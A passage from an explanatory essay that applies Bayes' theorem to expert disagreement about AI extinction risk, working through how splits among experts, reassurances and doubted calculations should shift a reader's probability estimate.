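One difference favours the sceptics. Bailey argues that developers are learning by trial and error, and he quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wants to release weaker systems first so that the company has more than "one shot to get it right". Aircraft makers improved in much this way. This is a real advantage over the first atomic bomb test, because the physicists could not run a smaller trial to see whether the atmosphere would ignite. But the method works only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, and if people survive each failure. Human extinction has no precedent, so the historical record has no cases of it to learn from.

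### Updating on a divided field

An UnHerd essay from June 2025 compares today's readers with someone following physics in the early 1930s. The chemist Frederick Soddy thought people might one day release the atom's energy, and Rutherford disagreed. A layperson could not tell who was right. Today Hinton and Bengio warn of extinction from AI, while LeCun has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The essay concludes that when eminent experts disagree, readers should be uncertain, and that uncertainty about the end of the world should scare them.

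Bayes' theorem shows that disagreement alone supports much less than this. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which 100 are dangerous. Suppose experts split into two camps over half of the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones. They then disagree about 50 dangerous technologies and 450 safe ones, so the chance that a disputed technology is dangerous is

50 / (50 + 450) = 10%

which is what it was before anyone asked the experts. The split matters only if it is more common for one kind of technology than for the other.

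| How often experts split over dangerous technologies | How often they split over safe ones | Risk if it started at 1% | Risk if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.9% | 25% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.7% | 7% |

Nobody has measured these rates. People argue about most important technologies, which suggests that the rates are fairly close. But it is unusual for a large share of a field's researchers to say their own work might kill everyone. Physicists were not split this way over the Large Hadron Collider. A reader who finds this persuasive might choose the third row. Even in that row, the starting estimate affects the answer much more than the split does.

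A low probability of extinction can still be frightening, so the UnHerd essay may be right about how to feel. If so, it is because the stakes are so large, which is the reason Price gives. Readers who have already allowed for the split among experts would count the same evidence twice if they lowered their estimate because LeCun is reassuring or raised it because Hinton is worried, since both opinions are part of that split.

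Distrusting a dismissal has a limited effect too. In the earlier example, the experts' reassurance lowered the estimated risk from 10 percent to 5.8 percent. If a reader then learns that those experts would have said the same thing whatever the facts, the estimate returns to 10 percent. It does not rise above 10 percent, because a worthless assurance is not evidence of danger. A reader who started at 0.1 percent would go back to 0.1 percent.

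An assurance is a sign of danger only if experts give it more often for dangerous technologies than for safe ones, which might happen if companies work hardest to defend their worst products. If experts reassured people about 90 percent of dangerous technologies but only 45 percent of safe ones, an assurance would raise the estimated chance that a technology is dangerous from 10 to 18 percent. Nobody has shown that people who dismiss AI risk behave like this.

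How much the record of failed assurances should count therefore depends on how extreme the dismissal is. Suppose a reader would put the risk from AI at 1 percent without Ng's calculation, and gives the calculation a generous 90 percent chance of being sound. The total risk is

(0.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>) + (0.1 × 1%) ≈ 0.1%

or about 10,000 times Ng's figure. If the history of similar calculations persuades the reader to lower that 90 percent to 50 percent, the total rises to 0.5 percent. Now suppose the same reader considers the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent, and again gives it only a 50 percent chance of being sound. The total is then about 0.7 percent, less than twice what the superforecasters said.
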